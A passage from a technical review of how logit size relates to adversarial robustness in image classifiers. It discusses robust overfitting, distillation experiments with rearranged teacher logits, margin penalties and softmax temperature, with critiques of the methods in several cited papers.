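With an average loss of 0.5, at most 11% of images can be misclassified with 99% confidence, and at most 22% with 90% confidence. For errors made with 50% confidence the limit is 72%, which is hardly a restriction. Adversarial training that only partly succeeds may therefore leave many low-confidence errors but few high-confidence ones.

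Wu and colleagues tested this on Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network. They attacked 1,000 correctly classified images, using 100 steps of PGD from ten random starts to make the network as confident as possible in a wrong class. They then rejected every image on which the network's confidence was below a threshold. The table gives the share of images on which the attack still produced a wrong answer.

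| Budget | No rejection | Rejection below 90% confidence | Rejection below 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 11% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.015 | 14% | 5.4% | 0.3% |
| 0.020 | 21.7% | 14.7% | 3.8% |
| 0.030 | 34.7% | 29.7% | 16.0% |

Confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well at small budgets but poorly at 0.030, about the budget used in training. The 99% threshold also rejected about a quarter of the unperturbed images. Rejection barely helped a network with standard training. At a budget of 0.010, the attack succeeded on 99.3% of images without rejection and on 98.9% with the 99% threshold. That threshold rejected only 7% of this network's unperturbed images, so a higher one would have made the comparison fairer.

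In a separate test at a budget of 0.030, Wu and colleagues searched for wrong answers with at least 90% confidence on 300 random test images. They found such errors on 26 images (8.7%) for the robust network and 277 for the standard one. The robust network's figure is almost certainly too low, because the table gives 29.7% for the same network, threshold and budget. The attack in the smaller test must have missed many confident errors.

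These results agree with those of Seguin and colleagues on the direction of the effect, but Seguin and colleagues used the gap on the unperturbed image to predict whether an attack would succeed, while Wu and colleagues used the confidence on the attacked image to judge whether the answer was right. Which answers pass a fixed confidence threshold also depends on the scale of the logits. Multiplying the robust network's logits by ten would not change its robust accuracy, but it would push most of its errors past the 99% threshold.

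### Large training logits and robust overfitting

Late in the 200 epochs of adversarial training, the maximum logits on the training images, which had been low with a skewed distribution, became large and roughly symmetric in distribution. The logit gaps came to closely resemble those of a standard network, yet Seguin and colleagues report that the networks remained highly robust. On the test images, the same networks' gaps were still mostly small, with a long tail.

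The change came after epoch 100, when the training schedule cut the learning rate, the size of each update to the weights, to a tenth of its value. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) had found another effect at this point, which they call robust overfitting. Their CIFAR-10 run also first cut the learning rate at epoch 100. Robust accuracy on test images peaked at 56.8% shortly afterward, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, even though the loss on attacked training images kept falling. In standard training, accuracy on test images usually keeps improving or levels off.

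Robust accuracy also fell on other datasets, from 61.0% to 54.4% on SVHN, from 28.1% to 21.4% on CIFAR-100, and from 37.3% to 14.5% on ImageNet with a budget of 4/255. Lowering the learning rate more gradually didn't prevent the decline and gave a lower peak.

Both findings have a simple possible explanation. Once a network classifies its training images correctly even under attack, larger gaps between the logits still lower the cross-entropy loss, so the logits on those images grow. Its predictions on new images are still uncertain, and the logits there stay small. Logit size would then mainly indicate how well the network has fitted the images that produced the logits. Comparing only the training-set logits of finished networks might show little difference between a robust network and one with no robustness.

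The late networks are also evidence against a direct effect of logit size. Their training logits approached those of a standard network, whose robust accuracy is zero, yet Rice and colleagues measured a drop in robust accuracy of about eight points over the same stage of training. A network can therefore have large logits on the training images and still be considerably robust on test images. *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that, if the classes are well separated and the perturbations are not too large, even networks that fit the attacked training images almost perfectly can resist attacks on new ones. The proof constructs such networks by hand, so it doesn't show that training would find them.

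Robust overfitting also complicates comparisons between logit penalties. Rice and colleagues found that stopping plain adversarial training at its best point gave a robust error of 43.2%, on par with the 43.4% reported for TRADES. Robust error differed by eight points between two stages of one training run, which is more than most logit penalties had improved adversarial training. A penalty that only delayed overfitting could therefore look like a better defence if the networks with and without it were both trained to the end.

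### A mathematical model of the small gaps

Seguin and colleagues also built a mathematical model to explain why robust networks have small gaps. It first simplifies the logits of each training image. The largest logit keeps its value, β, and the others take values at which the cross-entropy is stationary, meaning that small changes to them would neither raise nor lower it. They find these values by approximating the loss with the first few terms of a power series, assuming that the other logits are small compared with β. For misclassified images, the calculation gives stationary values only if β exceeds 3.5. They point out that the maximum logits of their robust networks also average about 3.5.

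The match is probably a coincidence. The slope of the exact cross-entropy with respect to a wrong class's logit is that class's probability, which is positive, so lowering a wrong logit always lowers the loss. The exact loss therefore has no stationary values of this kind. Those values and the threshold of 3.5 exist only because the series stops after a few terms.

The second part of the model estimates what an attack does to these logits. It considers a one-step attack that moves the image a fixed distance along the gradient, and assumes that the logits respond linearly. Since the gradients of a real network are too complicated to write down, Seguin and colleagues replace the network with what is essentially a linear regression from pixels to logits. Leaving out one smaller term for misclassified images, they arrive at

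change in gap ≈ −[ (1 − e) · a · G² + e · b · H² ]

where e is the error rate on the training set, G is the gap on correctly classified training images and H is the gap on misclassified ones. The factors a and b grow with the strength of the attack. If e is zero and a is 0.05, an attack reduces a gap of 2 by 0.2, or a tenth, and a gap of 10 by 5, or a half. The model thus predicts that networks with large gaps lose a greater share of them under attack. Small gaps on misclassified images help too, because they reduce the second term.

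Seguin and colleagues also apply the prediction to individual images, saying that those with large gaps undergo larger changes. But the loss in the formula is summed over the whole training set, so it is the same for every correctly classified image in a network. An image with a larger gap is then safer than one with a smaller gap, which is what they measured.

The square in the formula is harder to defend. If we multiply a network's logits by ten, any given perturbation changes the gap by ten times as much and removes the same share of it. Under the formula, the change would be 100 times as large. The error probably comes from leaving out the attack's division of the gradient by its length, which also grows with the logits. Without the extra factor, the formula gives no reason to expect networks with large gaps to be easier to fool.

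The late stage of adversarial training is also a problem for the formula, which depends on the gaps and errors on the training set. By then the gaps were large, yet the networks remained robust. Seguin and colleagues restrict their prediction about overfitted networks to those trained on unperturbed images, but the formula does not depend on how the network was trained.

### Copying a robust network's logits

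The distillation experiments are a much stronger test. *Adversarially Robust Distillation* (Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues, 2019) had shown that a student network can become robust by learning to match a robust teacher's outputs on unperturbed images alone. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 teacher reached 44.46% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, and a student of the same architecture trained this way reached 40.13%. Students of a standardly trained teacher scored 0.0%.

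Training on a robust teacher's outputs can therefore make a student robust. If the size of the logits causes this, any targets of the same size should work, whichever wrong classes receive the high values. Seguin and colleagues tested this by rearranging the teacher's logits.

The teacher was the adversarially trained network from epoch 40. Each CIFAR-10 training image had ten fixed target values, which were the teacher's logits averaged over several random crops and flips of that image. Training minimised the sum of the absolute differences between the student's logits and these targets.

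Suppose the teacher's logits for the cat photograph are the ones from the first section, with 4 for cat, 2 for dog and lower values for the rest. One experiment keeps the 4 for cat and shuffles the other nine values, so that truck might get the 2 and dog the −3. This changes only the order of the wrong classes, so the norm is still 6, the maximum logit 4 and the gap 2.

In a second experiment, Seguin and colleagues also corrected the teacher's mistakes. For each of the 19.6% of training images that the teacher misclassified, they swapped the value of the predicted class with that of the true class. In a third experiment, they took the ten values from the robust teacher but assigned them to classes in the order given by a standardly trained teacher.

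| Targets for the student | Unperturbed images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Robust teacher's logits, intact | 75.2% | 30.4% |
| Top class kept, other nine values shuffled | 77.6% | 13.3% |
| The same, with the teacher's errors corrected | 92.1% | 0.1% |
| Robust teacher's values in the standard teacher's class order | 87.9% | 0.00% |

All four students had the same ten target values for each image, so the norm, maximum and gap of the targets did not differ between students, but their robust accuracies ranged from 30.4% to zero. Training a student on targets with the small logits of a robust network is therefore not enough to make it robust.

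The experiments also indicate that the students mainly needed the teacher's outputs for the few highest classes. Keeping the top three in place and shuffling the rest preserved almost 80% of the intact student's robust accuracy, and keeping seven preserved about 99%. The teacher's errors also mattered, because students can learn from them which other class an image resembles. Correcting those errors removed nearly all the robustness that had survived the shuffling. The corrected targets kept the robust teacher's level of confidence for each image, so that confidence was not enough either.

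One plausible reason is that a robust network orders the classes by visual similarity. Images with similar logits in the adversarially trained network had similar colours and shapes, even when they belonged to different classes. In the standard network, images with similar logits mostly belonged to the same class but looked quite different. Which images were easy to classify also depended on the kind of network. When Seguin and colleagues ranked the images of each class by confidence, 11.8% of them moved by more than half the length of the ranking between a robust and a standard network, compared with 1.1% between two robust networks.

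### How far the distillation result reaches

Rearranging the targets preserves their logit norms, but the student's logits on test images can still have different norms. The student cannot predict the result of a random shuffle on a new image, so the output that minimises the absolute error for each shuffled logit is the median of the nine values, which is 0 for the cat photograph. The student would then return 4 for cat and 0 for everything else, with a norm of 4 instead of 6 and a gap of 4 instead of 2. Seguin and colleagues don't report their students' logits, so a difference in size may have contributed to the drop from 30.4% to 13.3%.

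This objection is weaker for the targets in the standard teacher's class order. The image determines that order, so a student can learn it and reproduce the small logits on new images. The student trained on these targets had no robustness, so it is the best evidence in the experiment that small logits are not sufficient for robustness.

The failure also began long before the last layer, where a network can easily rescale its logits. Seguin and colleagues measured how widely the perturbed versions of an image spread out in each layer. In students trained on corrected or standard-order targets, the spread grew quickly in the early layers, much as in a standard network, so fixing the size of the final outputs had not made the earlier layers less sensitive.

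All the students trained only on unperturbed images. The order of the wrong classes might matter less when training includes attacked images, because the attacks would force the student to become less sensitive. Goldblum and colleagues trained a small student to match its teacher's outputs even when the student's input was attacked. That student reached 50.22%, above the teacher's 44.46%, while the same student trained on unperturbed images scored 38.21%.

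The experiments also don't show whether small logits are necessary. Testing that would require a student trained on larger targets that keep the robust teacher's class order, and no row of the table has one. The nearest evidence comes from teachers later in training, which had larger logits on the training images. Students that copied a teacher from epoch 20 had nearly 40% robust accuracy, while those that copied one from epoch 200 had 0%, although the late teacher was still robust. Seguin and colleagues attribute this to the larger gaps in the late teacher's targets. But an overfitted teacher also makes fewer mistakes on the training images, and correcting mistakes had been harmful even when the gaps stayed small. Dividing the late teacher's logits by a constant before training the student would have helped to separate the two explanations, but Seguin and colleagues report no such test.

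Another of their results suggests that the problem is lost information about the wrong classes. Students that matched the logits of a teacher from epoch 100 had 25 points more robust accuracy than students that matched its softmax probabilities. The softmax hides the order of the wrong classes when the gaps between logits are large, because a class whose logit is 10 below the top one gets a probability below 0.005%.

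A robust teacher with intact outputs doesn't guarantee a robust student either. Goldblum and colleagues distilled an adversarially trained WideResNet with 45.75% robust accuracy into a small network, which scored 5.46%. On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy fell from 28.36% to 1.30%. Even students trained on adversarial images don't always benefit from a more robust teacher. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) relates their success to how often adversarial images made for the student also fool the teacher.

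Shao, Yi and colleagues (2021), in *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?*, obtained more robust students by also copying the teacher's gradients. They added a penalty on the difference between the two networks' input gradients:

distillation loss + λ · ‖∇ₓ loss of student − ∇ₓ loss of teacher‖

On CIFAR-10, this raised a student's accuracy under 20-step PGD from 5.97% to 17.81% and slightly improved its accuracy on unperturbed images. On ImageNet, robust accuracy rose from 1.5% to 37.5%. Ordinary distillation matches the teacher's outputs on the training images, and therefore matches the logit gaps in the numerator of the linearised radius. The extra penalty acts on the gradients in the denominator, but it constrains only the gradient of the loss, a weighted combination of the class gradients, so it doesn't fix every gradient gap. The improvement still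 suggests that matching the teacher's logits on unperturbed images had not given these students its low sensitivity.

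## Smaller logits as a by-product of training, 2022 to 2024

The student networks of Seguin and colleagues were trained on suitably small target logits, yet some of them had no robustness. If small logits don't make a network robust, the simplest explanation for why robust networks have them is that adversarial training sets a task the network cannot complete. Larger logits lower the cross-entropy loss on images the network gets right and raise it on images it gets wrong, so a network that keeps making mistakes achieves a lower loss with small logits. Shafahi and colleagues suggested this in 2019. A toy model based on their suggestion predicts when small logits should accompany robustness.

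### The best logit size when some images stay wrong

Suppose there are two classes and an attack has perturbed every training image. The network classifies a fraction r of these images correctly, each with a logit gap of m, and the rest wrongly, each with a gap of −m. Suppose also that training can no longer change which images the network gets right, only the size of m. The average cross-entropy is then

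loss(m) = r · log(1 + exp(−m)) + (1 − r) · log(1 + exp(m))

The first term falls as m grows and the second rises. The slope is zero where (1 − r) · exp(m) = r, so the best gap is

m = log( r / (1 − r) )

The optimum is 2.2 if the network classifies 90% of the perturbed images correctly and 0.4 if it classifies 60% correctly. At 100% there is no finite optimum, which is the case of infinite logits that Kanai and colleagues started from. At the optimum, the network's confidence equals r, the fraction of perturbed images it classifies correctly, so a network that is right 60% of the time does best with 60% confidence.

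With ten classes and equal logits for the nine that the network doesn't predict, the best gap between the predicted class's logit and the others is log(9r / (1 − r)), where r is the fraction of training images classified correctly. The gap is 4.4 at 90% accuracy and 2.6 at 60%. Label smoothing with a strength of 1 − r gives the same formula, so unavoidable errors on 10% of the training images limit the logits as much as smoothing of 0.1 does.

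In a real network, the gap varies between images. If the network can distinguish the images an attack is likely to defeat, it can produce small gaps on those and larger ones on the rest. This would produce the skewed distribution that Seguin and colleagues saw, with most gaps near zero and a long tail of large ones.

The toy model doesn't describe where the decision boundary lies, so any relation between logit size and robustness has to come from whatever changes r. A larger training budget makes the attack stronger and lowers r. It usually also makes the network more robust at a fixed test budget, until the task becomes too hard to learn. A better fit at the same training budget, for example from a larger network, raises r. Here are three invented networks, with the gaps from the two-class formula:

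| Network | Training budget | Perturbed training images classified correctly | Best logit gap | Robust accuracy on test images at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4/255 | 90% | 2.2 | 35% |
| B | 8/255 | 60% | 0.4 | 50% |
| C, larger than B | 8/255 | 75% | 1.1 | 55% |

B is more robust than A and has smaller logits, while C is more robust than B and has larger logits. The by-product account therefore predicts that the correlation between logit size and robustness changes sign depending on what varies between the networks. If small logits were the main source of robustness, the correlation should be negative in both comparisons.

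The results from Shafahi and colleagues' three training conditions fit the first half of the prediction, although the weak and strong attacks had the same budget but different steps. Training logits grew late in adversarial training, which fits the second half, since by then the network classifies most perturbed training images correctly. However, robust accuracy on test images fell during the same stage. The r in the formula refers to training images, so overfitting can raise both r and the logits without any benefit on new images.

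A direct test would vary the training budget and network size separately and record the logits each time. The large comparisons of 2022 and 2023 didn't do this, but one of them covers fit at a fixed budget in detail.

### 1,344 networks at one training budget

In *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) trained 1,344 networks on CIFAR-10, all with a budget of 8/255. They varied eight settings: the architecture, training method (standard training, plain adversarial training, TRADES or MART), number of attack steps, optimiser, batch size, and whether training used image augmentation, extra data or early stopping. For each network, they computed a range of measures on the training images and compared them with the robust generalisation gap, which is robust accuracy under ten-step PGD on the training images minus that on the test images.

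The measures closest to logit norm, which was not included, were the average cross-entropy on perturbed images and the probability margin, which is how far the true class's probability exceeds that of its competitors. Across all the networks, Kendall's rank correlation with the generalisation gap was 0.79 for the margin on perturbed images and −0.78 for the cross-entropy. Networks that fitted the perturbed training images more confidently lost more robust accuracy on new images. Kim and colleagues conclude that increasing the margin beyond a certain point harms robust generalisation, and *Understanding Adversarially Robust Generalization via Weight-Curvature Index* (2024) gives the same interpretation.

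Much of the correlation follows from arithmetic. Some networks reached 100% robust accuracy on the training images, but none exceeded about 65% on the test images, so those that reached 100% must have a gap of at least about 35 points. Only such networks can have an average margin close to 1. A network with no robustness on either set has a gap of zero, so a smaller gap does not always mean better robust generalisation, although *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) interprets it that way.

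To find out which settings the correlation depended on, the researchers held one setting fixed at a time, computed the correlation over the networks that shared it, and averaged the results. The margin's correlation stayed at 0.79 (standard deviation 0.01) with the architecture fixed, but fell to 0.59 (standard deviation 0.38) with the training method fixed and to 0.48 (standard deviation 0.39) with the number of attack steps fixed. Part of the overall correlation therefore reflects differences between training methods.

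They also grouped the networks that had nearly equal cross-entropy on perturbed training images. Within these groups, the margin's correlation with the generalisation gap was only 0.13, so the margin added almost no information beyond the loss.

Test accuracy is more useful than the generalisation gap for judging the by-product account. Robust accuracy on test images was high where the cross-entropy on perturbed training images was between 0.5 and 1.0. A network with a much higher loss has not learned the task, and one with a much lower loss has probably overfitted. At a fixed training budget, robustness therefore seems to rise with the confidence of the fit up to a point and then fall. The rise corresponds to the step from B to C in the table. But cross-entropy depends on both the scale of the logits and the number of errors, so this is indirect support.

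Among networks with similar cross-entropy, the size of the input gradient on unperturbed images was the best indicator of the generalisation gap, with a correlation of −0.35. Networks with larger gradients had smaller gaps, which seems to conflict with any account based on sensitivity. The likely reason is that this is the gradient of the loss, not of the logits, so it is small wherever the network is very confident in the right answer, however steeply its logits change with the input. Small loss gradients on the training images may simply be another sign of overfitting. Grouping the networks by their loss on perturbed images removes only part of this effect.

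Kim and colleagues repeated the analysis on more than 100 models from RobustBench for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The margin and cross-entropy measures again correlated strongly with the generalisation gap. The researchers often lacked the models' training details, so they could not apply the same controls.

Correlations like these also depend on which networks are in the collection. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) added networks trained on random labels, some of which scored lower on measures of complexity than networks trained on the true labels, so low complexity did not guarantee a small generalisation gap. *Position* (2025), a critique of such measures, recommends that a measure should not vary with changes that leave a network's behaviour the same, because otherwise it is hard to tell whether the measure reflects a cause. The raw logit norm does not meet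 this requirement because it depends on scale.

### Confidence with and without adversarial training

The toy model also predicts low confidence. A network whose confidence matches its accuracy on perturbed images will tend to be underconfident on unperturbed ones, where it makes fewer errors. In *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022) compared the softmax confidence, not the logits, of 71 robust models from RobustBench with that of standardly trained networks of the same architectures. The robust models were generally less confident, even on unperturbed images, while the standard ones were highly confident whether they were right or wrong.

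Grabinski and colleagues matched the architectures of the robust and standard models, which rules out architecture as an alternative explanation. However, many of the robust models had trained on additional data and their standard counterparts had not. The study also did not match the rest of the training recipe, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the attack.

Two architectures, an ensemble of three pretrained networks and one using hypersphere embedding, were exceptions because their networks had unusually low confidence both with and without adversarial training. Hypersphere embedding normalises the features and the weights of the last layer so that only the angle between them affects the loss. The versions without adversarial training show that an architecture can produce low confidence without making a network robust.

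The calibration figures are harder to interpret. Calibration error measures the mismatch between a model's confidence and its accuracy. On unperturbed images, Grabinski and colleagues report average errors of 0.67 for the standard CIFAR-10 models and 0.19 for the robust ones. A network that is 95% accurate and almost always certain would normally have an error of about 0.05. Their formula contains an adjustable exponent that can give the worst mismatches far more weight, which may explain why the numbers are so large. The numbers are still useful for comparing the two groups, but not as average differences between confidence and accuracy.

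Their evidence that robust models have merely overfitted to gradient-based attacks is also weak. Under the gradient-free Square Attack, the standard networks did as well as the robust ones or better. Kanai and colleagues had used the same attack to bring the accuracy of standard CIFAR-10 networks close to zero, so the version used here was probably much weaker.

CIFAR-100 is a mild problem for the toy model. Robust networks make more errors there than on CIFAR-10, so under the toy model they should be less confident. Grabinski and colleagues report that the robust models behaved similarly on both datasets, while the standard models were less confident on CIFAR-100. However, the formula concerns accuracy on perturbed training images, which they didn't report, and a network with 100 classes may fit its training set better than its test accuracy suggests.

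### Correctly classified and misclassified images

If errors keep the logits small, it makes sense to look separately at the images a network classifies correctly and those it gets wrong. Yin and Ruan (2024) did this in *Boosting Adversarial Training via Fisher-Rao Norm-based Regularization* while studying a different problem, the loss of accuracy on unperturbed images that adversarial training causes. They wanted a measure of a network's complexity that depends on what the network computes, not on the particular weights it uses. For example, doubling the weights of one layer and halving those of the next can leave every output the same.

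They chose the Fisher-Rao norm. For a simple network with L layers, it is

(Fisher-Rao norm)² = L² · average of (∇_z loss · z)²

where ∇_z loss is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits. With cross-entropy, the product in brackets comes to Σ p_i z_i − z_y, the average logit weighted by the softmax probabilities minus the true class's logit. For the cat photograph, it is 3.42 − 4 = −0.58.

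Yin and Ruan then replaced the norm with a simpler upper bound, the largest distance between the true class's logit and any wrong class's logit. For the cat, the largest distance is to automobile, 4 − (−3) = 7. The bound is loose, and the bound and the norm can move in opposite directions. Tripling the cat's logits reduces the size of the bracketed product from 0.58 to 0.02 but raises the bound from 7 to 21. A conclusion about the bound therefore may not apply to the norm.

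Their main quantity compares this distance on the two groups of training images. If C is its average over correctly classified images and M its average over misclassified ones, then

Γ = (C − M) / M

With averages of 10 and 8, Γ is 0.25. Yin and Ruan show that Γ appears in upper and lower bounds on the network's Rademacher complexity, a standard measure of how well a family of networks can fit random noise.

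They plotted M against C during the training of small networks on CIFAR-10. The slope was 0.5 for standard training and 0.8 for fully adversarial training, so Γ falls from about 1 to 0.25 if the lines pass through the origin. Widening the network from 50 to 5,000 hidden units had the opposite effect, lowering the slope from 0.73 to 0.55, which corresponds to a rise in Γ from about 0.4 to 0.8. A harder task and a better fit thus moved Γ in opposite directions, much as they move the gap in the toy model. But Γ is a ratio that compares the logits on right and wrong answers, so it doesn't measure their overall size.

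Yin and Ruan related Γ to another kind of generalisation gap, the difference in cross-entropy on unperturbed data between adversarially and standardly trained networks. Networks with a higher Γ roughly tended to have a larger gap after 10 epochs of training but a smaller one after 1,000. Yin and Ruan varied the width of the network and the weight of the adversarial loss, both of which directly affect Γ and the gap, so the correlation may not mean that either affects the other.

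Their training method follows the change of sign. It adds a penalty on the difference between correctly classified and misclassified images in the first epoch, no penalty in the middle of training, and the reversed penalty near the end, starting at epoch 100 of 110 for their ResNets. The implementation also differs somewhat from the theory. It replaces logits with softmax probabilities, and after two further simplifications the penalty for each group is the variance of the wrong classes' probabilities. A second version adds a term that pairs the probabilities of each unperturbed image with those of its perturbed version, using misclassified images early in training and correctly classified ones late.

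With plain adversarial training on ResNet-18, the first version raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 44.94% to 46.50%. Using only the early phase gave 43.86%, and using only the late phase gave 45.18%. The full benefit seems to require both phases, though the theory doesn't explain why the early phase alone would lower accuracy.

Yin and Ruan reported mixed results under AutoAttack for TRADES, MART and a variant of TRADES, each tested on two architectures trained with a million generated images. Both versions of the method raised accuracy on unperturbed images in all twelve comparisons, by up to 2.4 points. Robust accuracy rose in six comparisons, by at most 1.0 point, and fell in the other six, by up to 2.2 points. This is reasonable for a method meant to recover lost accuracy on ordinary images, but it is little evidence that changing the logits this way makes networks more robust.

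The method differs from the Fisher-Rao regularisation in *Adversarial Robustness via Fisher-Rao Regularization* (Picot, Messina and colleagues, 2021), which penalises a distance between the softmax outputs for an image and its perturbed version.

### Logit growth as an obstacle to wider margins

Liu and Chan (2022), in *Boosting Adversarial Robustness From The Perspective of Effective Margin Regularization*, argue that the growth of the logits does damage during training. Once a network classifies an image correctly, it can lower the loss by scaling up its logits without moving the decision boundary any further from the image. As the loss approaches zero, so does its gradient, which leaves little signal for moving the boundary. With two classes and a logit gap of m, the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the gap has magnitude 1/(1 + exp(m)), which is 0.12 at a gap of 2 and about two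 billionths at a gap of 20. On a pure by-product view, by contrast, logit size only reflects how well the network has fitted its task, and limiting it should change nothing important.

They measure the distance to the boundary with what they call the effective margin:

effective margin = smallest value, over wrong classes j, of (z_y − z_j) / ‖∇z_y − ∇z_j‖₂

This is the linearised radius with the ℓ2 norm of the gradient difference in place of the ℓ1 norm, so rescaling the logits doesn't change it either.

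To widen the margin, Liu and Chan penalise the gradient of every logit at each training image:

loss = cross-entropy + λ · Σ_j ‖∇ₓ z_j‖²

For a given wrong class, the logit gap is the margin multiplied by the length of the gradient difference. Cross-entropy is lower when the gap is large, and the penalty keeps the gradient difference small, so the network has to increase the margin. Logit squeezing penalises large logits and therefore a large gap, which the network can reduce equally well by shrinking the margin or the gradients. This may be why squeezing without noise failed.

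They first tested the penalty on small networks. On MNIST, they used 20-step PGD with a budget of 0.1, a third of the usual budget. On CIFAR-10, they used ten-step PGD with a budget of 0.031. The margins are averages over correctly classified test images.

| Training | MNIST, unperturbed | MNIST, PGD | MNIST, margin | CIFAR-10, unperturbed | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
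| Standard, weight decay 0.001 | 98.41% | 24.41% | 1.12 | 82.10% | 0.68% | 0.30 |
| Standard, weight decay 0.01 | 96.54% | 48.41% | 1.31 | 55.77% | 4.19% | 0.41 |
| Standard, gradient penalty | 97.50% | 87.56% | 2.24 | 69.78% | 16.37% | 0.70 |
| Adversarial, weight decay 0.001 | 98.68% | 92.62% | 2.34 | 60.27% | 32.47% | 1.09 |
| Adversarial, gradient penalty | 98.68% | 92.78% | 2.42 | 62.79% | 33.41% | 1.08 |

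Weight decay, which penalises the squared size of all the weights, is the more direct test of the argument about scale. Raising it tenfold widened the margin only slightly and, on CIFAR-10, lowered accuracy on unperturbed images by 26 points. The gradient penalty did much better. On MNIST it brought a network with standard training within about five points of an adversarially trained one.

The gains from standard training were measured only with PGD, and several earlier penalties had looked just as good until someone ran a stronger attack. The wider margins don't prove that the network is robust, because its gradients could be small at the images but larger a short distance away.

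Adding the gradient penalty to adversarial training gained only 0.2 points on MNIST and 0.9 on CIFAR-10. Such small gains would be expected if both accounts are partly right. Adversarial training leaves some perturbed images misclassified, which stops the logits from growing, and the loss keeps adjusting the decision boundary without an extra penalty. A simpler explanation is that adversarial training already makes the gradients small, so a second method with the same effect adds little.

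Liu and Chan also cite proofs that, in networks without residual connections or normalisation layers, gradient descent eventually maximises the margin relative to the size of the weights. In such networks, growing logits would slow the margin's growth but not prevent it. However, this margin is not the distance from an image to the decision boundary, and real training stops before the margin reaches its maximum. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness* (2019) had found a different flaw, that standard training raised the smallest margins to achieve high accuracy but significantly reduced the average margin.

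The evidence from large networks is better because it includes AutoAttack results. Computing the gradient of every logit is slow when there are many classes, so Liu and Chan penalised the gradient of a single weighted average of the logits, with more weight on larger logits. For this comparison, they tuned the baselines' weight decay and used a separate set of images to choose when to stop training each method. This guards against crediting a penalty that merely delays overfitting.

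| Training of a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 | Unperturbed images | 100-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 87.35% | 52.30% | 50.31% |
| Adversarial, gradient penalty | 85.74% | 54.62% | 52.20% |
| Adversarial, hypersphere embedding | 84.53% | 59.80% | 51.88% |
| TRADES | 82.95% | 56.17% | 52.19% |
| TRADES, gradient penalty | 83.03% | 56.89% | 52.73% |
| TRADES, hypersphere embedding | 79.61% | 57.99% | 51.49% |

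The penalty on the gradient of the logits raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.9 points with plain adversarial training, 0.5 with TRADES, and between 0.8 and 1.3 with MART and two versions of MAIL. These gains are small but consistent. An older penalty on the gradient of the loss, which a network can satisfy simply by becoming very confident, added only 0.1 points to plain adversarial training.

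These gains don't show that logit growth was limiting robustness, because the penalty acts on the gradients and could help even if large logits did no harm. Hypersphere embedding tests the effect of scale more directly, since it prevents the network from lowering its loss by enlarging the features or the weights of the last layer. It raised the accuracy of adversarial training by 7.5 points under 100-step PGD but only 1.6 under AutoAttack, and with TRADES it lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.7 points.

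## Setting logit scale by temperature and penalties, 2024 to 2026

Hypersphere embedding controls the scale of the logits by changing the last layer. The softmax temperature controls it through the loss. The temperature τ is a number that divides every logit before the softmax:

p_i = exp(z_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j / τ)

Ordinary training uses a temperature of τ = 1. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even, so a network needs larger logits to reach the same confidence. In *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification and Adversarial Robustness*, Xuan, Yang and Li (2025) trained classifiers at eight temperatures from 0.1 to 100, then set the temperature back to 1 for every test and attack. They trained without adversarial images, yet accuracy under PGD rose from zero to more than 90% at high temperatures.

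### Two attacks that disagree

The main experiments used a ResNet-50 trained from scratch and a vision transformer pretrained on a larger dataset and then fine-tuned. The two attacks, each with the usual budget of 8/255, were 20-step PGD on the cross-entropy and the Carlini-Wagner (C&W) attack, which optimizes the logit gap.

| Training temperature | ResNet-50, CIFAR-10, unperturbed | ResNet-50, CIFAR-10, PGD | ResNet-50, CIFAR-10, C&W | Transformer, CIFAR-100, PGD | Transformer, CIFAR-100, C&W |
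|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90.05% | 0% | 27.79% | 0% | 23.71% |
| 1 | 94.26% | 0% | 19.19% | 0% | 31.97% |
| 10 | 95.41% | 0.56% | 39.79% | 58.71% | 34.96% |
| 30 | 95.26% | 91.09% | 43.35% | 86.25% | 36.07% |
| 100 | 95.05% | 94.29% | 37.32% | 86.99% | 31.84% |

At temperature 100, PGD fooled the ResNet on less than 1% of the images the network had classified correctly, but the C&W attack fooled it on more than half of the test images. The PGD result therefore does not reflect true robustness. If it did, a network without adversarial training would beat the leader of RobustBench by 20 points. On the transformer, raising the temperature from 1 to 100 added 87 points of accuracy under PGD and none under C&W.

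Even the C&W figures are probably much too high. At temperature 1, PGD fooled the ResNet on every image, but the ResNet still classified 19.19% of images correctly under the C&W attack, so the C&W attack missed adversarial examples that PGD found. The rise from 19.19% to 43.35% may only mean that it missed more adversarial examples.

### Why PGD may have stopped moving

Xuan and colleagues say that the attack gradients are "not attenuated" because they attacked at temperature 1. This would be true if the raw logits were about the same size in every network, but the training loss makes their size depend on the training temperature. A network trained at temperature 30 needs raw logits 30 times larger to reach the same loss as one trained at temperature 1.

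If the logits do grow in proportion, a gap of 4 becomes 120. With nine wrong classes at equal logits, the factor 1 − p_y, which sets the size of the cross-entropy gradient, falls from 0.14 to about 7 × 10⁻⁵². The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds the gradient to zero and PGD stays at its starting point.

This would also explain why accuracy under PGD jumped so abruptly, from 0.56% at temperature 10 to 91.09% at temperature 30. PGD's step doesn't depend on the gradient's size, so the attack stalls only when the gradient reaches exactly zero, which happens at a logit gap of roughly 100.

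The explanation remains an inference, because Xuan and colleagues report neither average logit norms nor how often the gradient was zero. Weight decay and the smaller gradients at high temperature may well keep the logits from growing in full proportion to the temperature. The paper's plots do show that PGD left the logits almost unchanged in networks trained at high temperatures. Logits would also stay unchanged if the networks were insensitive to perturbations, but the C&W attack succeeded within the same perturbation budget, so they were not.

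Xuan and colleagues offer a different explanation. They argue that training at a high temperature puts an image at nearly the same distance from all the wrong classes, so the gradient points towards all of them at once and PGD has no clear direction to follow. They also say the gradient is weak, which seems to contradict their statement that it is not attenuated.

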